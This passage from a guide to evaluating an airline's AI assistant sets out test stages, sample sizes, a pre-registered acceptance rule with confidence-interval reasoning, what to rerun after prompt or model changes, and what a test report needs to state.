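| 2. Pairs | 12 six-rule prompts × 15 messages; the six with P1 × 15 more that omit the booking reference | 270 | Each rule's pass rate with and without each other rule |
| 3. Rule count | 12 prompts each with 3, 9 and 12 rules × the first 15 messages from stage 2 | 540 | Per-rule and all-rules rates at each count |
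| 4. Conversations | Full prompt, nine designed conversations × 10 wordings × 3 runs | 270 | Average and every-time rates |
| 5. Must-pass rules | Full prompt, 300 messages each for L2, P2 and P3 | 900 | Number of breaches |
| 6. Real use | Full prompt, 400 random real conversations × 1 run | 400 | All-rules rate |

The total is 2,620 scored replies. Confirming five suspect pairs from stage 2 would add 1,860. In stage 4, an eighth reply requires seven earlier ones. If the model writes all the earlier replies, the stage's 270 scored replies take 1,170 calls.

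For stage 3, the airline arranges its rules in a circle, as described earlier, and reuses the first 180 replies from stage 2 as the results for six rules. The total is 720 replies across four rule counts, more than the 300 to 500 that Harada and colleagues needed for stable forecasts. An airline that expects to add rules soon should include them in a fifth, longer list, while one that doesn't can skip this stage.

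The first four stages are for finding and fixing problems, and the last two are for deciding whether the assistant is ready. The airline shouldn't look at the messages for stages 5 and 6 while it is still editing the prompt. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to keep such data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide also advises starting with small runs to catch bugs and agreeing on the method before collecting results.

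The airline therefore writes down its acceptance rule in advance. It will launch only if:

- none of the 300 replies for each must-pass rule breaks that rule, after people have read every reported breach and 100 of the passes;
- at least 372 of the 400 replies in stage 6 keep every applicable rule;
- at least 372 of those 400 replies also give the customer the right answer or a correct refusal.

With 372 passes out of 400, the lower end of the Wilson interval is just above 90%. An assistant whose true all-rules rate is 95% would meet this condition about 97% of the time, and one at 93% only about half the time. The requirement for must-pass rules is also strict, since an assistant that breaks P2 in only 0.2% of injury conversations still has a 45% chance of at least one breach in 300. To allow one breach and still show that the rate is below 1%, the airline would need 473 replies. If the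 assistant fails any condition, the airline should fix the problem and repeat the final stages with new messages, because rerunning the old ones until they pass would not show that the assistant obeys the rules.

### What to rerun after a change

Repeating the whole plan after every edit would be wasteful, but testing only the edited rule would miss its effects on the others.

| Change | What to rerun |
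|---|---|
| A rule has new wording | The compatibility check, the six stage 2 prompts that contain the rule, and stages 4 to 6 |
| The airline adds a rule | The compatibility check, two prompts that each combine the new rule with six old ones × 30 messages, and stages 4 to 6 |
| The airline changes models or versions | Everything, starting with the combinations the old model failed |
| The checker changes | Human validation, then new verdicts on the saved replies |
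| No known change | A fixed sample every month, because the provider may have altered how it runs the model |

A rerun will rarely give the same pass rate, so the airline has to decide how large a drop matters. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a drop in the pass rate of more than a chosen margin, and proposes three possible verdicts instead of two.

Suppose the airline's margin is three points. The old prompt passed 380 of 400 conversations, and the new one passed 360 of the same 400, failing 28 that used to pass and passing 8 that used to fail. The drop is five points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 7.9. The new prompt is almost certainly worse, but the drop could be smaller than the margin, so the airline needs to run more conversations to find out.

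The airline should also look at the 36 conversations whose results changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an overall reliability score can hide improvements and declines on individual tasks. Some of the 36 will have changed by chance, so the airline should run each several times with both prompts before trying to explain the change.

### What to report

The airline should keep every message, reply and verdict, along with the settings that produced them. A shorter report for managers or customers still needs to include the following.

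| What to state | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the order and placement of the rules | The airline tested a different prompt from the one it deploys |
| Model version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | A model update, or replies that the test cut short |
| What breaks each rule, and what triggers it | A lenient definition that turns breaches into passes |
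| The number of rules in the prompt, and how often each one applied | A rule with a perfect record that no message ever tested |
| How the airline chose the messages | A pass rate from designed tests presented as the rate in real use |
| The number of different messages, and of runs for each | Repeats counted as independent evidence |
| Per-rule and all-rules rates, each rule's own rate, and every must-pass breach | A serious failure lost in a good average |
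| Confidence intervals, and whether they treat messages or single checks as the unit | A difference that could easily be chance |
| The checker's misses and false alarms, measured against human labels | A judge that passes almost everything |
| The number of refusals, cut-off replies, retries and exclusions | Failures removed before scoring |
| Whether a pass means once, on average or every time, and in how many tries | The best of several attempts presented as typical |
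| How many pairs or prompts the airline compared, and which findings it confirmed with new runs | A false alarm presented as a discovery |
| The acceptance rule, and when the airline set it | A target chosen to fit the results |
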